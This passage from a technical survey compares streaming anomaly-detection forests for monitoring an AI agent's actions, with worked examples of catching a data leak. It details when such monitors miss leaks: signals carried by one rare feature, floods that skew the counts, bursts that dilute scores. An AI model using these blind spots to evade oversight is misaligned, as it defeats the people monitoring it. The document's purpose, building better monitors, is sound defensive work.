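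Never updating the counts can be just as harmful. In the experiment where the traffic switched from email to web, the version with fixed counts did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.387. Updating the counts raised the AUROC to 0.996.

In recent tests on network attacks, however, updating the counts did not improve detection. Mungari, Bifet and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, used a neural network to turn connections between computers into vectors, then scored them with Half-Space Trees. On all seven of their datasets, freezing the counts after an initial sample gave an AUROC at least as high as updating them. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.985 with frozen counts and 0.876 with updated counts. Mungari and colleagues note that large numbers of anomalies distort the counts, and some cyberattacks produce floods of connections.

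So updating seems to help when normal behaviour changes and to hurt when attacks are frequent. An earlier version of the algorithm in Ting's report was designed to handle both cases by replacing the counts only after the crowded regions had changed for several windows in a row. The section on keeping the baseline current covers how fast to update the reference window, which depends on how the agent's work drifts.

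### How a telling feature gets lost

The trees choose features at random, whether or not those features are informative. If there are d features and a path has 15 cuts, the chance that the path includes at least one cut on a given feature is

1 − (1 − 1/d)¹⁵

With 50 features, the chance that a path of 15 cuts includes a particular feature is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. Suppose a flag for new recipients is the only sign of the quieter leak. On average, only six or seven of the 25 trees will cut on that flag along the leak's path. In the others, the leak gets the same score as a normal window. For a point that stops after eight cuts, the chance of a cut on the flag is only 15%.

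The problem is much smaller when many features change at once, as they do in the odd session. The table shows the chance that a path of 15 cuts includes at least one of the features that reveal the anomaly.

| Features in the vector | One revealing feature | Eight revealing features |
|---|---|---|
| 11, as in the previous section's example | 76% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 26% | 93% |
| 768, as in the text embeddings of one call | 2% | 15% |

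Summing the scores across trees can hide the flag further. An agent with repetitive work produces many nearly identical points, which often stay together to the bottom of a tree. A tree where a point stops at depth 15 with r = 100 adds about 3.3 million to the point's score, while one where it stops at depth 5 with r = 20 adds 640. A few trees can therefore account for almost the whole total. If none of them cuts on the flag, the leak's score will barely differ from a normal one.

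The original experiments could not have revealed this weakness because none of the datasets had more than ten features. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2016) raises the same general objection that randomly halving a space with very many dimensions does not produce a tree fine enough to detect anomalies.

One of Ting's results suggests that the trees can still work with many features. On Arrhythmia, a dataset with 274 features, a forest of 100 trees with up to 20 cuts per path had an AUROC of 0.84, slightly better than the 0.82 for scoring by distance or density. The abnormal records may differ from the normal ones in many features at once, which would make them more like the odd session than the quieter leak.

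Adding trees makes the 26% more dependable but does not raise it. Doubling the depth to 30 would raise it to 45%, but each tree would then need about two billion nodes. A developer could instead switch to a detector designed for many features, such as *xStream*, which Manzoor, Lamba and Akoglu (2018) report is particularly effective on noisy data with many dimensions.

A remedy that needs fewer resources is to remove features that add little and enter the important ones several times. With five copies of the new-recipient flag among 54 features, the chance of a cut on it rises from 26% to 77%. But the developer then has to decide in advance which flags matter, and avoiding that decision is part of the reason for using an unsupervised detector.

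## Forests that score by how easily a point is isolated

If a program keeps cutting a dataset in two at random places, a point unlike the rest takes far fewer cuts to isolate than a point with many others nearby. The number of cuts is the point's isolation depth. The forests in this section use isolation depth or a closely related measure, whereas Half-Space Trees count nearby points. Unusual points have shallow depths, and each method converts depth into an anomaly score that is higher for more unusual points.

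### The original isolation forest

Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou published the isolation forest in 2008. The algorithm grows each tree as follows:

1. Take a random sample of n points, usually 256.
2. Pick a feature at random.
3. Pick a random cut between the lowest and highest values of that feature in the sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side of the cut until every point is alone.

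Suppose the sample contains normal windows in which the document agent read between 100 and 400 kilobytes, plus one odd window in which it read 900. A random cut on this feature has a 500 in 800 chance, or 63%, of landing between 400 and 900 and isolating the odd window. A window near the middle of the normal range typically takes ten or more cuts to isolate.

The anomaly score of a point x is

s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n))

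where E(h(x)) is the point's average depth across all the trees and c(n) is the depth to expect in a tree of n points. An isolation tree has the same structure as a binary search tree, a standard way of storing sorted data. As Ma, Ghojogh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection*, this gives

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, with H(i) ≈ ln(i) + 0.5772

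For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2. A point with an average depth of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.2), or 0.76, and one with an average depth of 12 scores 0.44. A point at the expected depth scores 0.5. Even a point that the first cut isolates in every tree scores only 0.93.

Many versions save time by stopping at depth 8. If m points are still together there, the program adds c(m), an estimate of the number of cuts it skipped, to their depth. A point that stops with ten others gets a depth of about 12.

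The small sample also helps the forest detect tight groups of anomalies. The 40 file reads in the leak produce nearly identical windows, and separating them would take many cuts. A random sample of 256 from the day's 10,000 windows contains only about one of these 40 on average, so a typical tree doesn't have to separate it from its near-copies.

### Why the original needs a stored batch

Step 3 uses the range of the points at each node, so the program must hold the whole sample while it grows a tree. The cuts are then fixed, so the program must collect a new sample and grow new trees to learn new behaviour. The survey *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) describes a common way to adapt such methods to streams. The program trains an initial model, scores new points as they arrive and runs a separate test for drift to decide whether to update the model.

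Retraining an isolation forest for a single agent takes little computation. Ma and colleagues trained one on 768 records in 0.14 seconds, so a company could retrain the document agent's forest every hour, though it would still be up to an hour out of date.

A more serious problem is that the trees have no cuts outside the range of their sample. If no window in the sample has more than 400 kilobytes of reads, a new window with 900 takes the same path through every tree as an otherwise identical one with 400, and gets the same score. The new window may still look a little unusual, because windows at the edge of the range tend to score higher than those in the middle.

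A leak in which only the recipient is new is harder to catch. If no window in the sample had a new recipient, that feature is always 0, so no tree can cut on it and the leak gets the same score as a normal window. Half-Space Trees avoid this because the developer sets each feature's range in advance, so a tree can cut between 0 and 1 even if no agent has ever emailed a new address.

### Online Isolation Forest

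*Online Isolation Forest* (Leveni, Cassales and colleagues, 2024) replaces periodic retraining with small changes to the trees after every point. A typical setup has 32 trees, a reference window of the 2,048 most recent points and a leaf constant of 32, which controls how readily the trees grow. Each node stores a count of its points and the boundaries of the smallest box that contains them. For each new point, the algorithm does the following in every tree:

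1. **Add the point.** Follow the cuts down to a leaf, add 1 to the count at each node on the way and stretch any box that the point falls outside.
2. **Split a full leaf.** If a leaf at depth k has reached 32 × 2ᵏ points, cut its box at a random place on a random feature.
3. **Remove the oldest point.** Once the reference window is full, send its oldest point down the tree and subtract 1 from each node's count.
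4. **Merge thin branches.** If a node that has already split falls below 32 × 2ᵏ points, delete the branches under it and turn it back into a leaf.

The top of a tree therefore splits at 32 points, a leaf one level down at 64, and a leaf two levels down at 128. The tree comes to divide the data more finely where recent points are plentiful and more coarsely where they have become sparse.

Each leaf keeps a count of its points but doesn't store them, so when a leaf splits, the program has to estimate how many belong on each side. It scatters the same number of artificial points evenly through the leaf's box and counts how many fall on each side of the cut. If a leaf has counted 32 points, its box runs from 0 to 1,000 kilobytes, and the cut falls at 600, the program will put about 19 points below the cut and 13 above it, though the true numbers might be 29 and 3.

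The score has the same form as before:

s(x) = 2^(−E(D) / log₂(ω/η))

E(D) is the average depth, ω is the size of the reference window and η is the leaf constant. With a window of 2,048 recent points and a leaf constant of 32, the divisor is log₂(64), or 6. An average depth of 2 then gives a score of 0.79, and a depth of 6 gives 0.50.

If a point's leaf holds h points and h is more than 32, the program adds log₂(h/32) to the depth to stand in for further cuts. A point at depth k in such a leaf then has an adjusted depth of

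k + log₂(h/32) = log₂(h × 2ᵏ) − 5

The term h × 2ᵏ has the same form as the score that each Half-Space Tree contributes, but Half-Space Trees add the raw values, while Online Isolation Forest averages their logarithms. For the two trees in the previous section that contributed 3.3 million and 640, the logarithms are 21.6 and 9.3, so both noticeably affect the average.

Learning from each point immediately can lower the anomaly scores of later points in a burst. Suppose the reads in the document agent's leak fall in a leaf at depth 1 that already holds 20 points. The first suspicious read scores about 0.89. By the end of the burst, 40 more points have raised the leaf's adjusted depth to 1.9, which lowers the score to 0.80. Half-Space Trees usually avoid this drop by updating their counts in steps. However, the 40 points make up only 2% of a reference window of 2,048, compared with 16% of a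 window of 250, so they distort the larger window's picture of normal behaviour less.

The trees are also small. The splitting requirement doubles at each level, so a path has at most six cuts and a whole tree has at most about 20 cuts. The 32 trees and the stored points take up roughly half a megabyte for the 11 features in the document agent's vector, compared with about 26 megabytes for Half-Space Trees with their default settings.

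With so few cuts, though, the forest is more likely to miss an anomaly that shows in only one feature. A path of six cuts has a 44% chance of including a particular one of 11 features, compared with 76% for a path of 15. With 50 features, the chances are 11% and 26%. These figures assume that the feature has already varied. If every earlier email went to a known recipient, the first email to a new one expands the box of its leaf but doesn't create a cut, so the quieter leak still looks normal.

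### Robust Random Cut Forest

The Robust Random Cut Forest, which Sudipto Guha and colleagues published in 2016, can react to a feature the first time it changes. It keeps a sample of points in each tree and inserts a new point before scoring it. It also chooses features differently from an isolation forest. The wider a feature's range among the points at a node, the more likely the algorithm is to cut on it:

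P(cut on feature j) = (maxⱼ − minⱼ) / sum over all features i of (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The cut falls at a random place within the chosen feature's range. Features with wider ranges get more cuts, so the developer has to put all the features on comparable scales. For example, if one feature runs from 0 to 1,000 kilobytes and two others run from 0 to 5, the first gets 99% of the cuts.

To insert a point, the algorithm starts at the top node of the tree and stretches that node's box to include the point. It then draws a random cut from the larger box. If the cut falls in the newly added part, it separates the new point from all the others in the node, so the algorithm places the cut above the node and gives the new point its own leaf. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the new cut, keeps the node's existing one and repeats the process one level down.

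For example, suppose the vector has two rescaled features. In the existing sample, data read runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and average surprisal runs from 0.2 to 0.5. A new window has values of 0.9 and 0.56. It widens the two ranges from 0.3 each to 0.8 and 0.36, which raises their total by 0.56, from 0.6 to 1.16. The first cut therefore has a 0.56/1.16, or 48%, chance of isolating the new point.

The range rule ensures that the updated tree follows the same probabilities as one built from scratch. If the draw doesn't isolate the new point, it must have landed in the old box, where each feature still has a range of 0.3. The two features are then equally likely to provide the cut, as they were when the algorithm first built the tree, so the old cut can stay. This would not work if the algorithm picked features with equal probability, as an isolation forest does. Of the fresh trees whose first cut didn't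 isolate the new point, only 31% would have made that cut on data read, compared with half of the old trees. After many insertions, the trees would no longer resemble ones built from the current sample.

To delete a point, the algorithm removes the point's leaf and the cut just above it, then moves the other branch up one level. The resulting tree has the same distribution as one that never contained the point. A program can therefore keep the latest 256 points, for example, by inserting each new point and deleting the oldest.

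**Scoring a point.** A point's displacement is the total change in the other points' depths when it is removed from the tree. Removing a point moves every point in the neighbouring branch up one level, so its displacement equals the number of points in that branch. A window that the first cut isolates from 255 others has a displacement of 255, while a window that shares its last cut with a single neighbour has a displacement of 1.

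Displacement alone fails on points that are near-copies of each other, because removing one of the 40 reads moves only a few of the others. The method therefore also measures the effect of removing groups. For each branch that contains the point, it divides the size of the neighbouring branch by the size of that branch. It takes the largest ratio in each tree and averages these ratios over the trees.

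If a sample of 256 contains all 40 reads and the first cut separates them from the other 216 windows, each read scores at least 216/40, or 5.4. That score may not stand out, because a normal window scores at least 6 if a cut happens to separate it from six neighbours. A sample spread over the whole day would contain fewer of the reads, so each would score higher.

The method does better than an isolation forest on the quieter leak. Suppose a vector has 50 features, and the normal windows at the top of a tree span 0.2 on each feature except the new-recipient flag, which is always 0. Inserting the leak, whose flag is 1, raises the sum of the ranges from 9.8 to 10.8. The first cut therefore has a 1/10.8, or about 9%, chance of isolating the leak, and the chance grows further down the tree as the other ranges shrink. In an isolation forest with the same sample, the chance is zero at every level.

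### Isolation Mondrian forest

Ma and colleagues' isolation Mondrian forest builds a similar tree using random times. Each node has a "split time", which is its parent's time plus a random delay that tends to be shorter for nodes with wider boxes. When a new point falls outside a node's box, the algorithm draws another delay, which tends to be shorter the further out the point is. If the parent's time plus this delay is earlier than the node's split time, the algorithm inserts a new cut above the node. In the example with two features, the new point again has a 48% chance of being isolated at the top.

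The score comes from the isolation forest's formula. Mondrian Pólya forests, covered in the next section, use the same kind of tree to estimate density instead.

Ma and colleagues don't describe a way to delete points. After a month of 10,000 actions a day, each tree would have 300,000 leaves, and behaviour that the document agent had stopped long ago would still count as normal. Their running-time analysis also assumes that the program recalculates the scores of earlier points, although they suggest limiting this to a recent window in practice.

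In tests on stored data, the isolation Mondrian forest had a higher training-set AUROC than an isolation forest on five of eight datasets. The largest gain was on a small wine dataset, from 0.80 to 0.99. On SMTP, the email traffic from the Half-Space Trees experiments, its AUROC was slightly lower (0.87 against 0.91), and it took about 16 times as long to train.

The online tests split each dataset into five parts. On SMTP, the method's AUROC after the last part was 0.93, compared with 0.69 for the best of three other online methods. But Ma and colleagues rescored all the points after each part, so earlier points benefited from later data. They also spread the anomalies evenly across the parts. A live monitor has neither advantage. None of the other three methods was a forest, so the test doesn't show whether this method is better than Half-Space Trees or a Robust Random Cut Forest.

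### The update rules side by side

*Streaming Isolation Forest* (Liu, Cassales and colleagues, 2025) combines isolation trees with reservoir sampling and updates the trees by regrowing parts of them. Reservoir sampling keeps a fixed number of points from a stream by giving each new point a chance to replace a stored one. In the textbook version, every point since the start of the stream is equally likely to be in the sample, so after a month of the document agent's work, a new window would have less than a 0.1% chance of entering a sample of 256. A version that follows drift therefore has to favour recent points.

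The Adaptive Isolation Forest, also from 2025, uses ordinary isolation trees and replaces some of them as the stream changes. According to CapyMOA's documentation for *AdaptiveIsolationForest*, the algorithm rates trees by combining their size with their maximum mass. By default, it uses 100 trees and a sliding window of 256 points, and generates 10 candidate trees for each replacement.

| Method | When a new point arrives | How old points leave | What the program stores |
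|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Nothing changes until retraining | All at once, at retraining | The trees, plus a batch of points for retraining |
| Online Isolation Forest | Counts rise and full leaves split | One at a time; thin branches merge | Small trees and the latest points |
| Robust Random Cut Forest | The tree may gain a cut at any level | One at a time; the tree closes the gap | A sample of points in each tree |
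| Isolation Mondrian forest | The tree may gain a cut at any level | They never leave | Every point seen so far |
| Streaming Isolation Forest | It may enter a tree's sample, and parts of trees regrow | New points replace them in the sample | A fixed-size sample for each tree |
| Adaptive Isolation Forest | It joins a sliding window, and new trees may replace old ones | They drop out of the window, and trees built on them wait for replacement | Whole trees and the latest points |

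Robust Random Cut Forest looks like the best match for the document agent, at least in theory, because it can react to the first email to a new recipient and still forget old behaviour. Online Isolation Forest makes more sense when the stream is much faster, for instance when one monitor covers thousands of agents and the vector has few features.

### Reported accuracy and speed

The published tests are less useful for choosing a method than the designs are. Leveni and colleagues compared Online Isolation Forest with Half-Space Trees, the Robust Random Cut Forest, LODA (which combines many simple histograms) and iForestASD, which retrains an isolation forest on a sliding window. They report that Online Isolation Forest was consistently the fastest, about as accurate as the other online methods, and nearly as accurate as methods that retrain periodically. Its main advantage is therefore speed,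 which a company whose agent takes 10,000 actions a day hardly needs.

The comparison used PySAD's versions of the rival methods. PySAD's Half-Space Trees lack the original's size limit by default, so the results may understate how well the original works. The data also arrived in chunks of 100 points, so the running times are only a rough guide to the delay for a monitor that scores one action at a time.

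The newer Streaming Isolation Forest has a stronger claim to accuracy, as its developers report higher AUROCs than eight leading algorithms across 23 benchmark datasets. But Cassales, Bernhard Pfahringer and Albert Bifet worked on the Online, Streaming and Adaptive forests, and Fei Tony Liu, who helped invent the original isolation forest, worked on the Streaming and Adaptive ones. An independent comparison would be more convincing, especially on agent traces. For the Adaptive Isolation Forest, CapyMOA's documentation reports an AUROC of 0.81 on a small sample of electricity data, which shows that the code runs but is little evidence of how well the method detects anomalies.

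Developers can run their own comparison with fairly little work, since CapyMOA includes Half-Space Trees and every method in the table except the original isolation forest and the isolation Mondrian forest. A sensible test would be to replay a few weeks of the agent's log with some staged leaks inserted and check where each detector ranks the leaks.

### Finding out which feature raised the score

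A reviewer can't tell from an isolation score of 0.8 whether the cause was the recipient, the amount of data or the timing. *Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial IoT Data Streams* (Paupério, Risca and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations to Online Isolation Forest for a loom that weaves patterned fabric. For each new reading, the program takes one feature at a time, tries 20 evenly spaced values between that feature's current minimum and maximum, and records the isolation depth at each while holding the other features fixed. It then compares this curve with a running average of earlier curves. A feature whose curve differs sharply from the average gets a high importance score.

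For the document agent's 11 features, this would mean scoring each window 220 more times. That is practical with such small trees, and a monitor could limit it to the windows it flags. The reviewer could then see, for example, that the score would have been ordinary if the agent had read 300 kilobytes instead of 900.

Paupério and colleagues found that the loom's anomaly scores alone gave little useful guidance. The importance of the top three features matched known changes of raw material between production runs, as well as four other spikes. They call the results preliminary, give no accuracy figures, and warn that the curves can mislead where data is sparse. This matters for an agent monitor because the windows it flags usually lie in those sparse regions. The changes of raw material were also routine, as a new type of contract would be for the document agent.

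## Mondrian Pólya forests: estimating probability mass and density

A window with an isolation score of 0.8 is more unusual than one with a score of 0.5, but the 0.8 isn't an 80% probability of anything. The normal window's score of 1,664 in a Half-Space Tree isn't a probability either. A developer has to look at many past scores before choosing a sensible threshold.

*Interpretable Anomaly Detection with Mondrian Pólya Forests on Data Streams* (Dickens et al., 2020) introduces a forest whose scores are probabilities. Each tree divides the space of possible vectors into regions and estimates the probability that a new point will land in each one. If a region has a probability of 0.009, about 9 in every 1,000 new windows should land there, as long as the agent's behaviour stays the same. This probability doesn't directly measure the chance that the behaviour in those windows is harmful.

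The method combines two older ideas. A Mondrian tree cuts the space into regions, and a Pólya tree shares out probability among them.

### Cutting the space with a Mondrian tree

The Mondrian process cuts a box into smaller boxes at random times. It chooses each cut as a Robust Random Cut Forest does, favouring features with wide ranges. The average wait for a cut is 1 divided by the sum of the box's side lengths (Balog, 2015, *The Mondrian Process in Machine Learning*). The process then continues separately in each of the two new boxes, without resetting the time.

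The process stops at a time called the lifetime. In a square with sides of length 1, the first cut comes after 0.5 units of time on average. With a single feature whose range has length 1, the average number of cuts equals the lifetime, so a longer lifetime divides the space more finely.

*Mondrian Forests* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2014) turned this process into a decision tree that can learn from a stream. The isolation Mondrian forest in the previous section uses the same kind of tree. Each cut extends only across the smallest box that contains its node's points. Earlier online decision trees could only split leaves, but a Mondrian tree can also gain cuts higher up, so a tree updated from a stream follows the same probability distribution as one built from all the data at once.

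Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used their forest to classify labelled data. But the labels don't affect where the cuts fall, so an unsupervised detector can use the same trees.

### Sharing out probability with a Pólya tree

A Pólya tree starts with a probability of 1 for the whole space and divides it at every cut. Nobody knows the correct share for each side, so the tree describes it with a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, which behave like counts of the points on each side. The expected share of the first side is a/(a + b). If n₀ points then land on the first side and n₁ on the second, the update is simple addition:

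Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + n₀, b + n₁)

The starting values of a and b, called the prior, keep a side's share above zero even if no point has landed there. The program finds a region's probability mass by multiplying the expected shares along the path from the top of the tree to that region.

A Mondrian tree can't provide all the regions that this calculation needs, because it ignores the empty space outside its boxes. That is where a strange new window is most likely to land. The streaming version of the forest therefore treats each node in two steps:

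1. **Cut.** Divide the node's box in two, and divide its mass between the two sides.
2. **Restrict.** On each side, find the smallest box that contains the points. Divide that side's mass between the box and the empty space around it.

Each division has its own Beta distribution. Further cuts occur only inside the boxes, so every empty space becomes a leaf. The Mondrian tree already contains the boxes, so the program only needs to store seven more numbers per node.

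### A worked calculation

Suppose a tree contains 100 of the document agent's windows. Each window has only two features, data read and average surprisal, which the developer has rescaled to between 0 and 1. The first cut falls at 0.6 on data read, with 90 windows below it and 10 above. Every division starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior, which makes all possible shares equally likely.

| Region | Calculation | Mass |
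|---|---|---|
| The side above the cut | (10 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 11/102 | 0.108 |
| The box around its ten windows | 11/102 × 11/12 | 0.099 |
| The empty space beside that box | 11/102 × 1/12 | 0.009 |

All ten windows are inside the box, so the second division goes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(11, 1). The empty space gets 1/12 of the side's mass, and this share comes entirely from the prior. The same is true of every empty space in the tree, because every point the program adds ends up inside a box. The probabilities of the strangest windows therefore depend heavily on the prior, which the developer chose. If every division had started from Beta(0.1, 0.1), the mass of the empty space would be about 0.001 instead of 0.009.

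Dickens and colleagues use a more elaborate prior based on volume. For a node at depth d, the starting values add up to

γ(2d + 1)² for the cut, and γ(2d + 2)² for each restriction

where γ is a number that controls the strength of the prior. Each region's starting value is in proportion to its volume, so before any data arrives, probability is spread evenly over the space. The prior also gets stronger further down the tree, which stops a handful of points from having too much effect. In one example from the paper, a cut at depth 1 divides a box into equal halves, with two points in one half and one in the other. With γ = 1, each half starts at 4.5. The half with two points then gets 6.5/12 of the mass, or 54%, although it has 67% of the points.

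This prior can give too much mass to empty space when there are many features. A box that covers 80% of the range of each of 11 features fills only 0.8¹¹, or 9%, of the volume. At depth 5 with γ = 1, the prior would add the equivalent of 132 imaginary points to the empty space around such a box. If the box contained ten real points, the empty space would get 85% of the mass, and a window unlike any before it would look more normal than those ten points. Setting γ to 0.01 reduces the empty space's share to 12%. A developer who uses the document agent's 11 features should therefore try several values of γ before trusting the probabilities.

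### Adding and removing points

To add a point, the program updates the Mondrian tree. Then, at each cut on the point's path, it adds 1 to the count for the side the point falls on. It also adds 1 to the count for each box that contains the point. If a box stretches, its volume changes, so the program recalculates the prior at that node.

A live monitor should score each window before adding it to the tree. Adding the window either stretches a box to include it or gives it its own leaf, and the monitor can then no longer look up the mass of the empty space where the window landed.

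Deleting a point subtracts it from the counts but takes a little more work. If the point was on the edge of a box, the box shrinks. Smaller boxes are cut later on average, so the program has to check whether the cut still falls within the tree's lifetime. Because points can be deleted, a monitor can keep a sliding reference window, as it can with a Robust Random Cut Forest.

### When mass and density disagree

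A forest of T trees can score a point x in two ways. If Pᵢ(x) is the mass of the leaf where x lands in tree i, and Vᵢ(x) is that leaf's volume, then

mass(x) = (1/T) × sum over all trees of Pᵢ(x)

density(x) = (1/T) × sum over all trees of Pᵢ(x)/Vᵢ(x)

In both cases, a low value means the point is unusual. *Mass Distribution versus Density Distribution in the Context of Clustering* (2026) defines mass in essentially the same way, as the expected probability of the region that contains the point when random cuts create the regions.

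The two scores can rank points in opposite orders. In the worked calculation, the side above the cut has a volume of 0.4. The table compares a small box around the ten windows, with a volume of 0.04, to a large one, with a volume of 0.39.

| Region | Mass | Density with the small box | Density with the large box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around ten windows | 0.099 | 2.47 | 0.25 |
| Empty space beside it | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.90 |

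When the box is small, the empty space ranks as more unusual than the box by both mass and density. The large box leaves only a sliver of empty space, with more than three times the box's density, so a window in the sliver ranks by density as more normal than one in the box.

The volume-based prior prevents this reversal because it gives a sliver of space very little mass. Other reversals can still occur, and sometimes mass is the misleading score. With the small box and γ = 1, the volume-based prior gives the empty space a mass of 0.026. Suppose many cuts have divided a crowded part of the space into leaves, each with a mass of 0.01 and a volume of 0.001. A routine window in one of those leaves then has a lower mass than a strange window in the empty space, although the routine window's density is over 100 times higher.

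**Boxes with no width.** Density also can't be computed when a feature never varies. If the document agent has only ever emailed known recipients, every box has zero width on the new-recipient flag and therefore zero volume, so the program would have to divide by zero. A leaf with a single point has the same problem, since its box has no width on any feature. Dickens and colleagues skip the restriction step for single-point leaves, so that each one occupies its whole side of the cut. This doesn't help if a feature is constant across all the data, because that side has no width either. The developer could give every box a minimum width of, say, 0.01 on each feature, but halving that arbitrary width would double the density of a box that is flat on one feature.

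Agent data also falls outside the theory that supports density estimates of this kind. *Non-asymptotic Properties of Generalized Mondrian Forests in Statistical Learning* (2024) derives how quickly a related estimator approaches the true density as data accumulates, but it assumes that the true density is never zero or infinite. The document agent's data can violate both parts of this assumption. A window of five actions cannot contain five searches and five reads, so the density of that combination is zero. Windows that repeat exactly pile up at single points, where the density is infinite.

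**Changes of scale.** Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the density of data read is 0.004 per kilobyte at 10 kilobytes and 0.0002 at 900. Switching to natural logarithms multiplies each density by the number of kilobytes, which gives 0.04 and 0.18. The larger read now looks more normal than the smaller one, though the agent's behaviour is the same. The probability of reading between 800 and 1,000 kilobytes doesn't change.

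Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that better estimation can't remove this problem. Even with the exact density, a reversible change of representation could give every point the same density or reverse the points' ranking. They argue that, with unlimited data, which points a detector flags should not depend on such a change.

Scoring by mass only partly meets that standard. Le Lan and Dinh also point out that there are infinitely many ways to divide a space into a region with 95% of the mass and one with 5%. A detector therefore needs a rule for drawing the regions. A Mondrian Pólya forest draws them with random cuts, which fall more often on features with wide ranges. If the developer takes logarithms of the features, the cuts fall in different places and the leaves have different masses, so the scores still depend on the choice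 of scale.

### Scoring by mass and flagging by vote

Dickens and colleagues score by mass to prevent a few bad trees from distorting the average. Suppose a point has a density of 0.02 in 99 trees. In the last tree, it lands in a leaf with a mass of 0.01 and a volume of one millionth, so its density there is 10,000. That one tree raises the average density to about 100. Half-Space Trees have the same weakness when they add up their scores. Mass cannot exceed 1, so one tree out of 100 can raise the average mass by at most 0.01.

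Their rule for flagging a point limits the influence of each tree even further. It has two settings, ε and φ, both between 0 and 1:

- A point is an ε-anomaly in a tree if the mass of its leaf is at most ε.
- A point is an (ε, φ)-anomaly if it is an ε-anomaly in at least a share φ of the trees.

With 100 trees, ε = 0.01 and φ = 0.8, the monitor flags a window if its leaf has a mass of 0.01 or less in at least 80 trees. A reviewer can directly check a result such as "in 86 of 100 trees, this window fell in a region that should receive at most 1% of windows", whereas an isolation score of 0.76 does not estimate a share of windows.

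A high φ protects against bad trees but also makes it easier to miss an anomaly that shows in only one feature. If only 30 trees separate the quieter leak from normal windows, the forest will miss it at φ = 0.8. Lowering φ to 0.3 would catch it but would also flag every routine window that lands in a small leaf in at least 30 trees.

It is also easy to confuse ε with the false positive rate, which can be much higher. A tree with ten cuts on every path has 1,024 leaves, with an average mass below 0.001. Routine windows can easily fall in leaves with mass under 0.01, so setting ε to 0.01 may flag most of an agent's normal work.

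### How the forest did in tests

Dickens and colleagues tested forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10 and no limit on lifetime, and didn't tune these settings. They used datasets from the collection for PyOD, a Python library for finding outliers, and from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, a set of measurements over time. The datasets ranged from 129 to 567,479 points, and anomalies made up between 0.03% and 36% of each.

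The streaming version was compared mainly with a Robust Random Cut Forest of 500 trees, each with at most 256 points. In each trial, the method with the higher AUROC got rank 1 and the other got rank 2. The Mondrian Pólya forest had a mean rank of 1.47 against 1.53, which corresponds to 32 wins and 28 losses. If the two methods were equally likely to win each trial and the trials were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time.

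The 60 trials appear to be five runs on each of 12 datasets. Of all 40 datasets, the Mondrian Pólya forest had the higher average AUROC on 23 and the Robust Random Cut Forest on 17. If each dataset were a coin toss, a gap at least that large would occur about 43% of the time.

The paper also reports a paired test in which the Mondrian Pólya forest beat its rival with p < 0.001. The test seems to compare the five repeat runs on the same 12 datasets. If so, it is good evidence that the result would hold with different random cuts, but weak evidence that it would hold on new data. In the same set of tests, the isolation forest significantly beat the streaming Mondrian Pólya forest, yet its average AUROC on those datasets is lower in the paper's detailed results (0.82 against 0.84). The significance tests therefore deserve little weight.

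The near-tie in the averages hides large differences on single datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Mondrian Pólya forest | Robust Random Cut Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.979 | 0.644 |
| Thyroid | 6 | 0.948 | 0.744 |
| SMTP (email traffic) | 3 | 0.836 | 0.886 |
| Arrhythmia | 274 | 0.549 | 0.787 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 0.506 | 0.909 |

On Shuttle, the Mondrian Pólya forest was barely better than guessing, while Half-Space Trees scored 0.999 on the same data in their own paper's tests. The forest's result hardly varied over five runs, so chance is not the cause. The cause may be feature scale, because the forest's prior depends on volumes and the researchers rescaled features only in datasets with at least 50. A developer using the method on an agent should rescale every feature and run at least one other detector alongside the forest.

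The forest is probably fast enough for the document agent, since building it for the largest dataset took 92 seconds, or about 6,200 points per second.

None of these tests closely resembles live monitoring. The researchers built each forest from a whole dataset, including the anomalies, and reported no separate test on unseen points. The Numenta datasets come closest, because they contain real sequences and the researchers combined every ten consecutive readings into one vector, much like a window of actions. On seven of those ten datasets, the streaming forest and the Robust Random Cut Forest both had an AUROC below 0.65. Dickens and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the labels mark whole intervals as anomalous, even where the readings look normal. These tests therefore don't show that either method can reliably find anomalies in a stream.

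## Why probability scores near zero make rare events hard to flag

A Mondrian Pólya forest scores a window by the probability of the region it falls in, and a low score means the window is unusual. But when there are many regions, even the document agent's routine windows get probabilities close to zero. A reviewer who sees 0.0011 for a normal window and 0.00008 for a leak may reasonably wonder whether the difference is meaningful.

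Scores near zero are sometimes packed together but still in the right order, so the leak ranks as more unusual than normal work. If the order is wrong, as it sometimes is, the problem is far more serious because no threshold can correct it.

Scores can crowd near zero for at least five reasons, two of which the literature describes explicitly. Larroche and colleagues describe the effect of large sets of options, and Cortes (2021), in *Isolation forests*, describes the effect of averaging over trees. The worked examples for all five are derivations with invented figures, not experimental results.

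### What a logarithm changes

The usual response is to convert each tiny probability into surprisal, −log₂ p, so that rarer events get higher scores. A probability of 0.0011 becomes 9.8 bits, and 0.00008 becomes 13.6 bits. Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) call this score "bits of rarity" in *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* and note that it spreads probabilities over a larger range.

The ranking stays the same, however. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, write the AUROC of a probability score as

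AUROC = P(log p(x) > log p(x′))

where x is a random normal point and x′ is a random anomaly. A logarithm always rises when p rises, so log p(x) is greater than log p(x′) in exactly the pairs where p(x) is greater than p(x′). Taking the logarithm of a finished score therefore can't change its AUROC. Flagging every probability below 0.0001 also catches the same windows as flagging every surprisal above 13.3 bits.

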